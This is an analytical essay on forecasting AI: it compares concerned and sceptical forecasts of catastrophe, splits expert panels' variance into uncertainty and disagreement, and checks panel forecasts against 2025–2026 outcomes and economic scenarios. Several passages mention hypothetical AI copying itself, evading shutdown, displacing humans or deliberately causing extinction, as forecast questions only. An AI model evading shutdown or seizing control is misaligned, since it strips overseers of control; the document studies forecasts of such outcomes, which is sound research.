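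A reduction of one point in 22.7 is very small, but the 5% measures only how much of the disagreement is about whether this event will happen. It leaves out how Blake and Yael would interpret the event. Each person's estimate already averages over the answers they expect. If the two had agreed on the chance of a yes, their expected gap in percentage points would not have changed, however much either of them stood to learn. The gap shrinks only because Yael's probability of a yes is higher than the pair's combined forecast.

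We can check this by giving one side the other side's expectations. The median sceptic gives the evaluators' discovery a 1% chance, which implies a risk of about 0.11% when combined with the conditional estimates in the table. If the sceptic adopted the concerned group's 25% and kept everything else, the risk would rise to about 0.33%. Doing the same for economic growth, where the two groups' individual forecasts don't overlap, gives about 0.27%. Both results are still some seventy or eighty times lower than the concerned group's estimate, so most of the disagreement would remain even if the groups expected the same things in the coming decades. The calculation is rough because the medians in each row can come from different people, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures.

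Some events would push the two groups further apart. If the alignment researchers didn't halve their estimates, concerned participants would become more worried, while the median sceptic's forecast wouldn't change whether they did or not. Among the questions that would resolve before 2030, the most informative one for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Even people who agreed about the risk disagreed about what explosive growth would mean. Ten of the 22 participants thought it would indicate more danger, eight thought it would indicate less because people would have learned to control very capable systems, and four saw no difference.

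The conditional forecasts are shaky, and people may not know what would change their minds. One question was about two incidents by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that this would raise the risk to 37%. When the same group spent an hour on the question, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate without the incidents, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also tended to say that new policies wouldn't change their estimates much, but several then lowered their estimates because of new attention from policymakers.

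### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. These outcomes, caused by AI itself or by people misusing it, included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
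| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The periods don't add up to the totals because each figure is a separate median.)

Rosenberg and colleagues read this as a disagreement about when things will go wrong, and the groups' other forecasts support this reading. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045. The median sceptic expected this in 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics said it would never happen. Yet both groups thought there was a roughly 90% chance that "powerful AI", meaning AI that is better than humans at the thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, would arrive by 2100. The sceptics expected a long delay between that point and AI displacing humans, because the last few tasks would be hard to automate, robots would lag behind software, and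 people might decide against using the systems or find them too expensive.

But the comparison changes both the period and the list of outcomes. The concerned group's estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. With the wider list and the same deadline, it was under five times as high. Extending the deadline to 3023 lowered the ratio to 1.3. In relative terms, the wider list narrowed the gap more than the extra nine centuries did. In percentage points, however, the wider list increased the gap from 20 points to 27, and the longer period cut it to 10.

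The two groups roughly agreed on a total of 30% to 40% for the wider list, but they expected rather different disasters. For a collapse in well-being through human misuse of AI by 2100, the sceptics' median was 4%, higher than the concerned group's 2%. For AI deliberately causing extinction by then, the sceptics gave 0.02% and the concerned group 12%.

### Who has to prove what

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, will be extinct by 2100. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humans will keep living safely beside something more intelligent, given that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived.

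One concerned participant, Teshi, observed that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people list the things that must go right for it to survive. If each list has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the first method puts the chance of extinction at 3% and the second at 97%. Two people could be equally unsure about every step and still give very different forecasts, because each treats a different outcome as the default.

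The two groups also differed in how much they trusted theory. Several sceptics distrusted long chains of reasoning about future AI because they thought arguments like these usually turn out to be wrong. They wanted demonstrations, and the median sceptic would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators had found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. The concerned group gave theory more weight because they thought past cases were a poor guide to something unprecedented.

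The question about a theoretical solution to alignment is the best test of this difference, because the median forecast for such a solution was 5% in both groups. If one appeared, the concerned group's estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics' would stay at 0.1%, although it could also have fallen by a factor of ten. Since the groups agreed about how likely the event is, they could disagree only about what it would mean. However, experts chosen by the concerned side would decide whether a solution had been found, so sceptics who ignored the result may have distrusted those experts rather than theory itself.

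### Timing, trust or both

The gap seems to come partly from timing, though timing explains less of it than the thousand-year forecasts suggest. Sceptics expect AI to gain power over the world much later than the concerned group does, and that must lower their estimates for 2100. But when they assumed explosive growth by 2070, they still put the risk at only 0.5%, against the concerned group's 26%. The tournament's superforecasters put it at only 1% when they assumed transformative AI by 2070. Most of the remaining disagreement is about what powerful AI would do, especially whether it would develop goals that lead it to kill people.

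Different levels of trust in theory probably explain much of *that* difference, since forecasters have little else to go on. Someone who sets the arguments aside relies on humanity's long record of survival and gives a very low probability, while someone who accepts them gives a high one. The researchers may therefore be recording one disagreement about a model as two different best guesses. They could check by asking each sceptic how likely the main argument for AI risk is to be sound and how likely a catastrophe would be if it were. A sceptic who answered 1% and 20% would be doubting the model, while one who answered 50% and 0.2% would accept much of the reasoning and still expect humanity to survive.

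Neither project asked participants for a range around each probability. Many participants on both sides called their forecasts speculative, and one concerned participant described theirs as a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate". But these remarks can't show whether the sceptics were more confident in their estimate of 0.1% than the concerned group was in its estimate of 20%.

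## A panel that asks for ranges as well as best guesses

The Forecasting Research Institute began collecting ranges regularly in June 2025, when it launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel answers five or six questions about AI roughly once a month. Murphy and colleagues describe the first three surveys, in which 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

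Experts earn about $167 per survey and can win prizes for accuracy and for well-argued reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the experts the institute invited but 28% of those who responded. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who responded. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for these differences, which made no meaningful difference to the results.

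These surveys covered AI's progress, adoption and effects on society. The panel's later questions about catastrophe asked for a single probability, so the results on ranges don't apply to them.

### From three answers to a pooled curve

For most quantities, panelists give three quantile forecasts, at 25%, 50% and 75%, and the researchers score each one separately. For the 25% quantile, the scoring rule penalizes a forecast that is too high three times as much per unit as one that is too low. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by giving the value they think the outcome is three times as likely to exceed as to fall below, which is their true 25% quantile. Murphy and colleagues note that prizes can weaken this incentive if they go only to the top scorers, because an extreme forecast is then more likely to win.

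The researchers then fit a curve to each person's answers. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median answers for the three quantiles were 9%, 18% and 28%. If one expert gave exactly these answers, the researchers would choose the two parameters of a beta distribution so that its quantiles were as close as possible to them. Parameters of 1.5 and 6 give quantiles of 9.3%, 17.3% and 28.1%.

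This curve has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. It also implies a 3.5% chance that AI will assist more than half of all work hours, although the expert's answers establish only that this outcome is above the 75% quantile.

Finally, the researchers average everyone's curves into a pooled distribution and use the law of total variance to split its variance into uncertainty and disagreement.

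### Half uncertainty, half disagreement

Across the questions that asked for ranges, within-forecaster uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance in the experts' forecasts, and between-forecaster disagreement for 51%. Experts' best guesses were therefore about as spread out as the outcomes a typical expert considered possible. The shares for individual questions were also fairly close to half.

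| Question | Year | Middle half of the pooled distribution | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 2030 | 7.3% to 34.6% | 53% | 47% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars | 2027 | 2.7% to 20.1% | 53% | 47% |
| | 2030 | 6.9% to 46.2% | 53% | 47% |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs | 2027 | 1.1% to 6.8% | 41% | 59% |
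| | 2030 | 2.4% to 15.7% | 41% | 59% |
| | 2040 | 8.4% to 53.8% | 48% | 52% |

The researchers also asked about work hours at the end of 2025, a few months ahead. The pooled standard deviation was 5.7 points for that date and 22 points for 2030, and the within-forecaster share of the variance fell from 65% to 53%. Multiplying the shares by the total variances shows that the typical individual standard deviation rose from 4.6 to 16 points, while the standard deviation of the best guesses rose from 3.4 to 15. Experts were less sure about 2030, but their disagreement grew by a larger factor than their uncertainty.

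For drug discovery, the within-forecaster share rose with time instead, from 41% to 48%. This may be because experts already disagreed about what to count. The question defined an AI-discovered drug as one that probably wouldn't have been developed without AI capabilities from after 2022, and whether a drug meets that definition is a matter of judgement even if it is already on sale.

Among the public, within-forecaster uncertainty accounted for only 37% of the variance. This could mean that the public were more sure of themselves than the experts or that they disagreed more. The forecasts for self-driving cars in 2030 suggest that the answer depends on whether spread is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The median 25th and 75th percentiles were 5% and 20% for the public, and 8% and 35% for the experts. The middle half of best guesses ran from 5% to 29% for the public and from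 10% to 40% for the experts. In percentage points, the public had much narrower individual ranges and slightly less disagreement. Individual ranges were about equally wide as ratios, roughly fourfold for both groups, but the public disagreed more.

Experts' professions explain little of their disagreement. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of expert groups on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance would produce about 20. Some groups were small, so the comparisons could have missed modest differences, but the results don't support the common idea that economists are sceptical about AI and industry staff are enthusiastic.

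In their written reasons, the experts disagreed about the pace of AI progress. One thought there was wide consensus that AI was evolving rapidly, while another called the rapid scenario "unhinged". A third gave a wide range because they were unsure whether people have exaggerated AI's potential or underrate it because they want to believe human intelligence is unique. The panel's figure for within-forecaster uncertainty therefore includes some doubt about which model is right, as well as uncertainty about what will happen if a particular model is right.

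### Differences in width

A 49% within-forecaster share doesn't show whether experts were equally uncertain. For work hours in 2030, the average individual variance was about 256. That average could have come from every expert having a standard deviation of 16 points, or from half having 4 points and the other half about 22.

An expert who gave the median answers of 9%, 18% and 28% would have a variance of only about 190. The average variance across the experts was higher, so some of them probably had much wider ranges than this. But those experts may simply have expected more AI use, since a forecast centred on 40% has more room to vary in percentage points than one centred on 10%.

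Murphy and colleagues leave the gap between each forecaster's 25% and 75% quantiles to future work. The Forecasting Research Institute's summaries of four later surveys don't report these gaps either, though they sometimes give more than the midpoint of a typical forecast. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecaster in each group gave a 50% chance that at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each reach a valuation of $10 billion by a date in the early 2030s, and a 5% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a level of economic growth that the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance of reaching. These answers describe the tails better than quartiles do, but a group median doesn't show how much the individual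 tails differ. The institute already has the individual answers, so it could calculate the variance of the widths of individual forecasters' ranges without asking new questions.

Misunderstandings can also look like disagreement. The researchers dropped a question about AI in school classrooms after finding that panelists had interpreted it in opposite ways. If they had kept it, the two interpretations would have shown up as disagreement about best guesses.

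### A question about other panelists

Another misunderstanding affected one of the panel's most widely quoted results. The first survey described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cancer cures. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

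*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the researchers had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, rather than how likely each scenario was. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress, and expects 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The expert should then answer 21.5% (0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15%), more than twice the chance they give to rapid progress.

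The question also mixes uncertainty with disagreement. An expert who is unsure about AI might answer 23% because they think there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone will recognise it. Another might give the same answer because they are certain that people will still disagree, with 23% of panelists saying "rapid" and the rest saying something else.

The institute corrected the paper that same month to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design by saying that it can score a forecast of votes, whereas people in 2030 may not agree on how rapid progress has been. But correcting the paper couldn't fix answers from forecasters who had misread the question. At least one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question by mistake, and nobody knows how many others did the same. The researchers could have avoided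 the problem by asking for both the chance of each scenario and the expected vote.

The same post objected that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress. Anyone who expected less would have had to treat "slow" as the closest match, so a vote for it doesn't mean a panelist expects everything in its description. None of this affects the 49/51 split, which uses only the questions that asked for ranges.

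### Forecasts and outcomes

Some of the panel's forecasts can already be compared with what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of progress with forecasts by experts, superforecasters, company leaders and Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025. The table combines these comparisons with the institute's figures.

| Question | Typical forecast | Outcome |
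|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by the end of 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes with 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 20% chance by 2030 | Happened in September 2026 |
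| US work assisted by generative AI | 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The forecasts for mathematics were much too low. Only 23% of experts had a best guess of 90% or more on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and models passed that score more than four years before that date. Extending the earlier trend in a straight line would have given a higher forecast than the median expert's. The best score rose from about 1% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025, or two points a month. At that pace it would have reached 75% in the middle of 2027.

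The median expert must therefore have expected progress to slow. Experts with low forecasts often said that the fastest gains were over and that scores were approaching the flat end of an S-shaped curve. Those with high forecasts pointed to the recent arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and expected them to keep improving. The two groups disagreed about which view of how progress works to trust, and the results favour the second group.

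The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, only one of which had been solved when the panel made its forecasts. Todd reports that OpenAI's AI solved another, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. This doesn't prove the median expert's 20% forecast for 2030 wrong, because an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five. But if we spread that 20% evenly over the years to 2030, only about 4 percentage points fall before October 2026. The middle half of the experts gave answers from 10% to 50% for 2030, so the outcome is five times as likely at the top of that range as at the bottom.

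Other people did no better on this question. Todd, who was more optimistic than most about benchmarks, gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054.

The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and soon afterwards the Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% on the programming test, the median expert's forecast for 2030. A commenter on the report noted that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so scores can jump without a comparable jump in ability. The institute nevertheless concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, as experts had done in its 2022 tournament.

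Forecasts about AI's use at work were closer. The outcome of 5.7% was inside Todd's interval, and some of the error came from the data panelists were given. The researchers had told them that AI assisted about 2% of work hours in late 2024, but a later version of the same study implied about 4.1%. Forecasters who said 4% may therefore have underestimated the level while overestimating the growth. They were expecting the share to double, but current figures imply that it grew by only about 40%.

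Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had already reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right.

Checking forecasts for 2030 in 2026 makes forecasters look too cautious, because AI can exceed a forecast early, but nobody can show that a forecast was too high until the deadline passes. For example, the panel's forecast that self-driving cars will provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 may still prove much too high. However, this bias doesn't affect the forecasts for the end of 2025, and it can't explain why AI had almost reached the end-of-2026 forecast by May.

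### Low centres, narrow ranges or both

If an outcome is far above a forecaster's range, the centre may have been too low, the range too narrow, or both. A single miss doesn't show which. If many independent misses fall on both sides, the ranges are too narrow, but if they mostly fall on one side, the centres are biased.

All five outcomes in the table either exceeded the typical forecast or were about to. If the questions were independent and the best guesses unbiased, this would happen about 3% of the time. The questions aren't independent, because better language models affected all of them. Todd also didn't choose them at random. But the errors in mathematics and programming were so large that the experts' best guesses there were clearly too low, at least for this period.

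There is less evidence about individual ranges. By Todd's count, the outcome fell inside the interval for three of five panel forecasts and the other two forecasts were much too slow, although some outcomes are not yet final. If the intervals run from the 25% to the 75% quantile, as the panel's usually do, a well-calibrated forecaster would expect two or three of the five outcomes to fall inside them. Todd's record therefore gives no reason to think the ranges were too narrow, but five forecasts by one person are far too few to say much about the panel.

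The 49/51 split gives some evidence about everyone's ranges, even without the outcomes. Ana and Ben's best guesses for an AI milestone were 2035 and 2055, and each forecast had a variance of 8. If the milestone arrives in 2045, both are wrong by ten years, and their average squared error is 100. Any other year makes the average larger, so at least one of them must be much too confident.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole panel. If forecaster i has mean mᵢ, the panel's mean is m and the outcome is x, then

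average of (mᵢ − x)² = average of (mᵢ − m)² + (m − x)²

The left side is the forecasters' average squared error. The first term on the right is the between-forecaster disagreement, so the average squared error cannot be smaller than the disagreement. If the forecasters' ranges are the right width, the average variance of those ranges should match the average squared error over many questions. In that case, within-forecaster uncertainty must be at least as large as between-forecaster disagreement.

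The experts' shares of 49% and 51% narrowly fail this test, so their ranges would have been almost wide enough if the panel's mean had always been exactly right. If the mean typically missed by as much as the experts differed from one another, their standard deviations should have been about 44% larger. The public's shares of 37% and 63% imply that their standard deviations should have been at least 30% larger, even if the mean had always been exactly right.

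The experts' result is close enough that a different choice of curve could reverse it. Fatter tails would raise the within-forecaster share, and any misread questions would have exaggerated the disagreement. But the outcomes show that the panel's centres were far from perfect on mathematics and programming, so the experts' ranges were probably too narrow on those questions. For work hours in 2030, the shares of 53% and 47% allow for an error of about five percentage points in the panel's mean. The error at the end of 2025 was smaller, although errors usually grow with more distant deadlines.

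Todd's explanation of the low forecasts suggests how both problems can have the same cause. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would continue on the faster trend it had followed since 2024 or return to the earlier, slower one, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two. Suppose the slow trend implies a score of 20% and the fast one 60%, and a forecaster considers them equally likely. The mean, 40%, is a reasonable forecast, but a range of 35% to 45% allows only for small errors around it and leaves out both scores the trends imply.

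Todd also thinks forecasters should have paid more attention to ratios than to percentage points. When scores on a benchmark like FrontierMath are still low, an improvement from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects another two-point gain because the last gain was two points will forecast too little progress, and will probably give too narrow a range.

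### How the panel changed its mind

In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from the first survey, which allows a direct test of how resilient the forecasts were. Panelists estimated how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Each panelist divided 100% among the levels.

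According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the mean expected level among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. Superforecasters moved further, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public hardly moved. Experts also agreed more about the most likely outcome, with the share who chose level 8 rising from 38% to 53%.

Although these average changes are small, some participants changed their forecasts substantially. While 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% went up and 11% went down by more than one level. It is surprising that so many people lowered their forecasts this much while AI was beating most expectations. Some may have concluded that better models won't change society much, but others may just have given a different answer to a hard question on a different day. In a single survey, such noise would count as disagreement between forecasters.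 The researchers could measure it by repeating a few questions after a week, before there is much news.

In the same survey, the experts' median forecast for AGI was 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The experts' typical quartiles are 26 years apart, so they don't claim to know the date precisely. The institute again used the panel as a judge, but it avoided the earlier ambiguity by asking for the probability and date of a majority vote instead of the size of the vote.

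Their forecasts for the near future still seem too low. The panel answered questions about software tasks between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the longest tasks AI could complete with 80% success took human experts about 1.5 hours. Three days before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published the result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues thought the length of tasks AI could complete was probably growing at least fourfold a year. If that rate also applies at 80% success, AI will reach eight hours in early 2027.

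Todd, who reports correcting the earlier mistakes by the end of 2025, forecast about six hours for the end of 2026, with a range of roughly five to nine. The median expert's forecast was 3.4 hours, below Todd's whole range.

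## Forecasts conditional on the pace of AI progress

A forecast of what AI will do to the economy, or to humanity, depends on how capable AI becomes and on what happens once it has those capabilities. Experts whose forecasts differ may disagree about either. Researchers can find out which by asking for forecasts conditional on slow or rapid AI progress, and for the probability of each pace. Two experts who give the same conditional forecasts can disagree only about the pace of progress, while two who think rapid progress equally likely but expect different results from it disagree about the consequences.

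### Separating the two disagreements

Karger and colleagues used this method in their 2026 study of AI's effects on the US economy. They illustrated it with two invented forecasters of economic growth.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if slower | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% | 2% | 4.4% |
| B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

A and B disagree mainly about how likely rapid AI progress is. Each overall forecast is the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each condition. If B adopted only A's 40% chance of rapid progress, B's overall forecast would rise to 3.8%, closing two-thirds of the gap. If B instead kept its 10% chance of rapid progress and adopted A's growth forecasts, B's overall forecast would fall slightly, to 2.6%.

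For a whole group, Karger and colleagues split the pool's variance into four parts by applying the law of total variance several times. Sampling an outcome from the pool now means drawing a scenario, then a forecaster, then a growth rate from that forecaster's distribution for that scenario. In the table, pᵢ is the chance that forecaster i gives to rapid progress, and G is the gap between the pool's mean growth under rapid progress and under slower progress. For A and B, G is 5.4 percentage points. Both have a standard deviation for growth of 0.9 points under rapid progress and 0.6 points under slower progress.

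| Part of the variance | Calculation | Share for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within scenarios | Average variance of the individual conditional forecasts | 8% |
| Disagreement within scenarios | Variance of the forecasters' conditional means | 3% |
| Uncertainty between scenarios | Average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), times G² | 78% |
| Disagreement between scenarios | Variance of the pᵢ, times G² | 11% |

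For A and B, disagreement about the pace of AI progress (between scenarios) is more than three times as large as disagreement about its consequences (within scenarios).

### The economic study

Karger and colleagues ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, and took eight hours on average to complete. Only about 3% of the invited experts finished it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers by experience and continent.

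The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people by the end of 2030, not how widely people use it. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Under moderate progress, it can handle almost all such jobs that would take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do. Under rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

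On average, the economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. They next gave 10%, 50% and 90% quantile forecasts for growth and several other quantities, first overall and then assuming rapid progress. Assuming slow or moderate progress, they gave only a median. The table shows the economists' median answers for growth.

| Average yearly growth | 10% quantile | 50% quantile | 90% quantile |
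|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, overall | 1.0% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 2025–2029, rapid progress | 1.2% | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| 2045–2049, overall | 0.4% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| 2045–2049, rapid progress | 1.0% | 3.5% | 7.0% |

The economists also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% in January 2025 to 58.3% in 2050, or to 55% if progress is rapid.

The economists' answers show some disagreement about uncertainty. In their forecasts of growth to 2029 under rapid progress, they differed much more about how high growth could go than about their best guesses. The middle half of the 90% quantile forecasts covered 3 percentage points (4% to 7%), while the middle half of the 50% quantile forecasts covered 1.6 points (2.9% to 4.5%). If all the economists' ranges were equally wide, their 10%, 50% and 90% quantile forecasts would all be equally spread out. Neither the two-way split nor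 the four-part split includes this disagreement about uncertainty.

### Answers that contradict each other

The researchers had no full range for slower progress, so they combined the slow and moderate scenarios and inferred the range from the other answers. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a chance p, with mean m₁ and variance v₁ for growth, and has an overall mean m and variance v. The mean m₂ and variance v₂ for slower progress must then satisfy

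m = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₂

v = p × v₁ + (1 − p) × v₂ + p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₂)²

If an economist gives the median answers for growth to 2029, bell curves fitted to those answers have standard deviations of about 1.2 points overall and 1.7 under rapid progress. If this economist gives rapid progress a 14% chance, growth under slower progress must have a mean of 2.4% and a standard deviation of about 1 point. If the chance is 40%, the variance under slower progress would have to be negative, which is impossible, because the rapid scenario and the gap between scenarios would together produce a variance of about 1.55, more than the overall variance of 1.37.

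Karger and colleagues removed answers like these. They removed 11% to 21% of economists' answers, depending on the question, according to their text, but 5.7% to 15.6% according to their detailed results. For the public, the share reached 42%. Some of the people whose answers were removed may have had consistent beliefs that don't fit a bell curve well.

The removals probably affected the results, because an answer is more likely to fail the test if it combines a high chance of rapid progress with a narrow overall range. We can estimate the average chance of rapid progress among the remaining economists by dividing the rapid scenario's contribution to the total variance by the variance within that scenario. The estimate is about 11% to 13%, depending on the question, compared with 14% for all the economists, though some of the difference may come from people who skipped questions. Losing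 people who gave rapid progress a high chance reduces the measured disagreement about AI, and losing people with narrow ranges raises the average uncertainty.

### What the four-part split found

The table gives the results for the economists.

| Quantity | Year | Uncertainty within scenarios | Disagreement within scenarios | Uncertainty between scenarios | Disagreement between scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
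| GDP growth | 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| | 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Labour force participation | 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| | 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 2030 | 80.1% | 13.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| | 2050 | 79.0% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Individual uncertainty accounts for most of the variance in every row. For growth in 2030, its within-scenario and between-scenario parts add up to 83.6% of the total.

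The economists' best guesses for growth differed more when they assumed rapid AI progress. The published shares imply a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points under slower progress and 1 under rapid progress. Their individual uncertainty rose by less, from about 1.3 points to 1.7.

Disagreement was much larger for the labour force in 2050. Among AI experts, disagreement within scenarios made up 61.7% of the variance and uncertainty within scenarios 34%. Because disagreement exceeded uncertainty, the experts' ranges were too narrow, as were the public's in the panel. The experts' ranges would have needed to be about a third wider even if the group's mean were exactly right.

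### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

In a 2025 essay, Tom Cunningham looked at forecasts of AI and growth and concluded, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, forecasters largely agree about what very capable AI would do but not about whether it will arrive. Karger and colleagues quote the essay but reach the opposite conclusion. For growth in 2030, disagreement within scenarios is about fifty times as large as disagreement between them.

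The factor of fifty is partly an effect of splitting the variance of a yes-or-no event, which makes disagreement look small. But Cunningham's view would fail for these economists even if they were as divided as possible, with some certain of rapid progress and the rest certain that it won't happen. If the average chance of rapid progress and the gap in growth stayed the same, all the variance between scenarios would be disagreement, but that variance is only about 5% of the total, less than a third of the disagreement within scenarios.

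The small gap in growth between the scenarios limits the figure. The variances imply that economists expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to yearly growth until 2030. If two people agree on that effect but put the chance of rapid progress at 5% and 50%, their overall forecasts differ by 0.45 points. If they agreed that rapid progress would add 20 points, the difference would be 9 points.

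Cunningham could therefore be right about forecasters who expect AI to cause explosive growth, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may miss the most extreme views. They also capped growth at 10% when calculating the variances, though some AI experts forecast much faster growth. Still, even under rapid progress, no group's median forecast came near the 30% yearly growth that some researchers have discussed. If economists don't expect explosive growth even from AI that surpasses people at most tasks, they disagree with those researchers about economics as well as AI.

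In February 2026, a second group of forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, answered a shortened version of the survey. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the 10% in the main study. Yet both groups' median forecast for growth to 2029 was 2.5%. The comparison is rough, but this is what we would expect if the pace of AI progress mattered little to their growth forecasts.

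The scenarios are also ambiguous. Each one combines cognitive skills with robotics, so two economists who both assume rapid progress may imagine different AI systems. If their growth forecasts then differ, the split counts a disagreement about AI as one about economics. Karger and colleagues think the effect is small because most participants who departed from the descriptions assumed faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics. The conclusion for 2030 would reverse only if about half of the 16.1% were disagreement about AI.

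Combining slow and moderate progress has a similar effect. The economists disagreed most about the probabilities of these two scenarios, and the middle half of their estimates for slow progress ran from 17% to 60%. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 percentage points apart. With such a small gap, a spread of that size in the probabilities would account for less than 2% of the total variance.

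The results for 2050 are harder to interpret because the scenarios fix what AI can do in 2030 but leave the following twenty years open. Two AI experts who both assume slow progress until 2030 may still disagree about whether AI will be able to do most jobs by 2045. Their forecasts for the labour force would then differ even if they agreed completely about economics. Consistent with this, the AI experts' best guesses for 2050 had a standard deviation of about 6 points under rapid progress and 5 under slower progress, so they remained far apart in both scenarios. Researchers could separate disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about economics by describing AI's capabilities in 2045 and asking for the 2050 forecasts again.

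### Why uncertainty is 80% here and half in the panel

Across the six rows of results for economists, individual uncertainty makes up about 80% of the variance on average. Murphy and colleagues found 49% in the panel's first three surveys. The two studies differed in whom they surveyed, what they asked and how they processed the answers, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

In the February survey, the same panel answered the economic questions. For growth to 2029, the experts' median 10% and 90% quantile forecasts were 0.6% and 5.1%, which implies an individual standard deviation of about 1.8 points if forecasts follow a bell curve. The middle half of their best guesses ran from 2.2% to 3.1%, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Individual uncertainty therefore accounts for nearly 90% of the variance. This is a rough calculation because it ignores extreme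 best guesses, and some panelists had left since the first surveys. But the panel's even split clearly doesn't come from its members being unusually confident or divided about everything.

The most likely explanation is the kind of quantity being forecast. Forecasters can use decades of records on US growth to judge both a sensible best guess and how far a recession or a boom could move the result. They can therefore agree on a best guess and still be unsure about any particular five years. The panel's early questions were about quantities with almost no history, such as the share of work hours that AI assists. Without a shared record, forecasters have to choose a theory of how AI will spread, and their best guesses differ. This would also explain why they disagree so much about the labour force in 2050, for which the past may be a poor guide.

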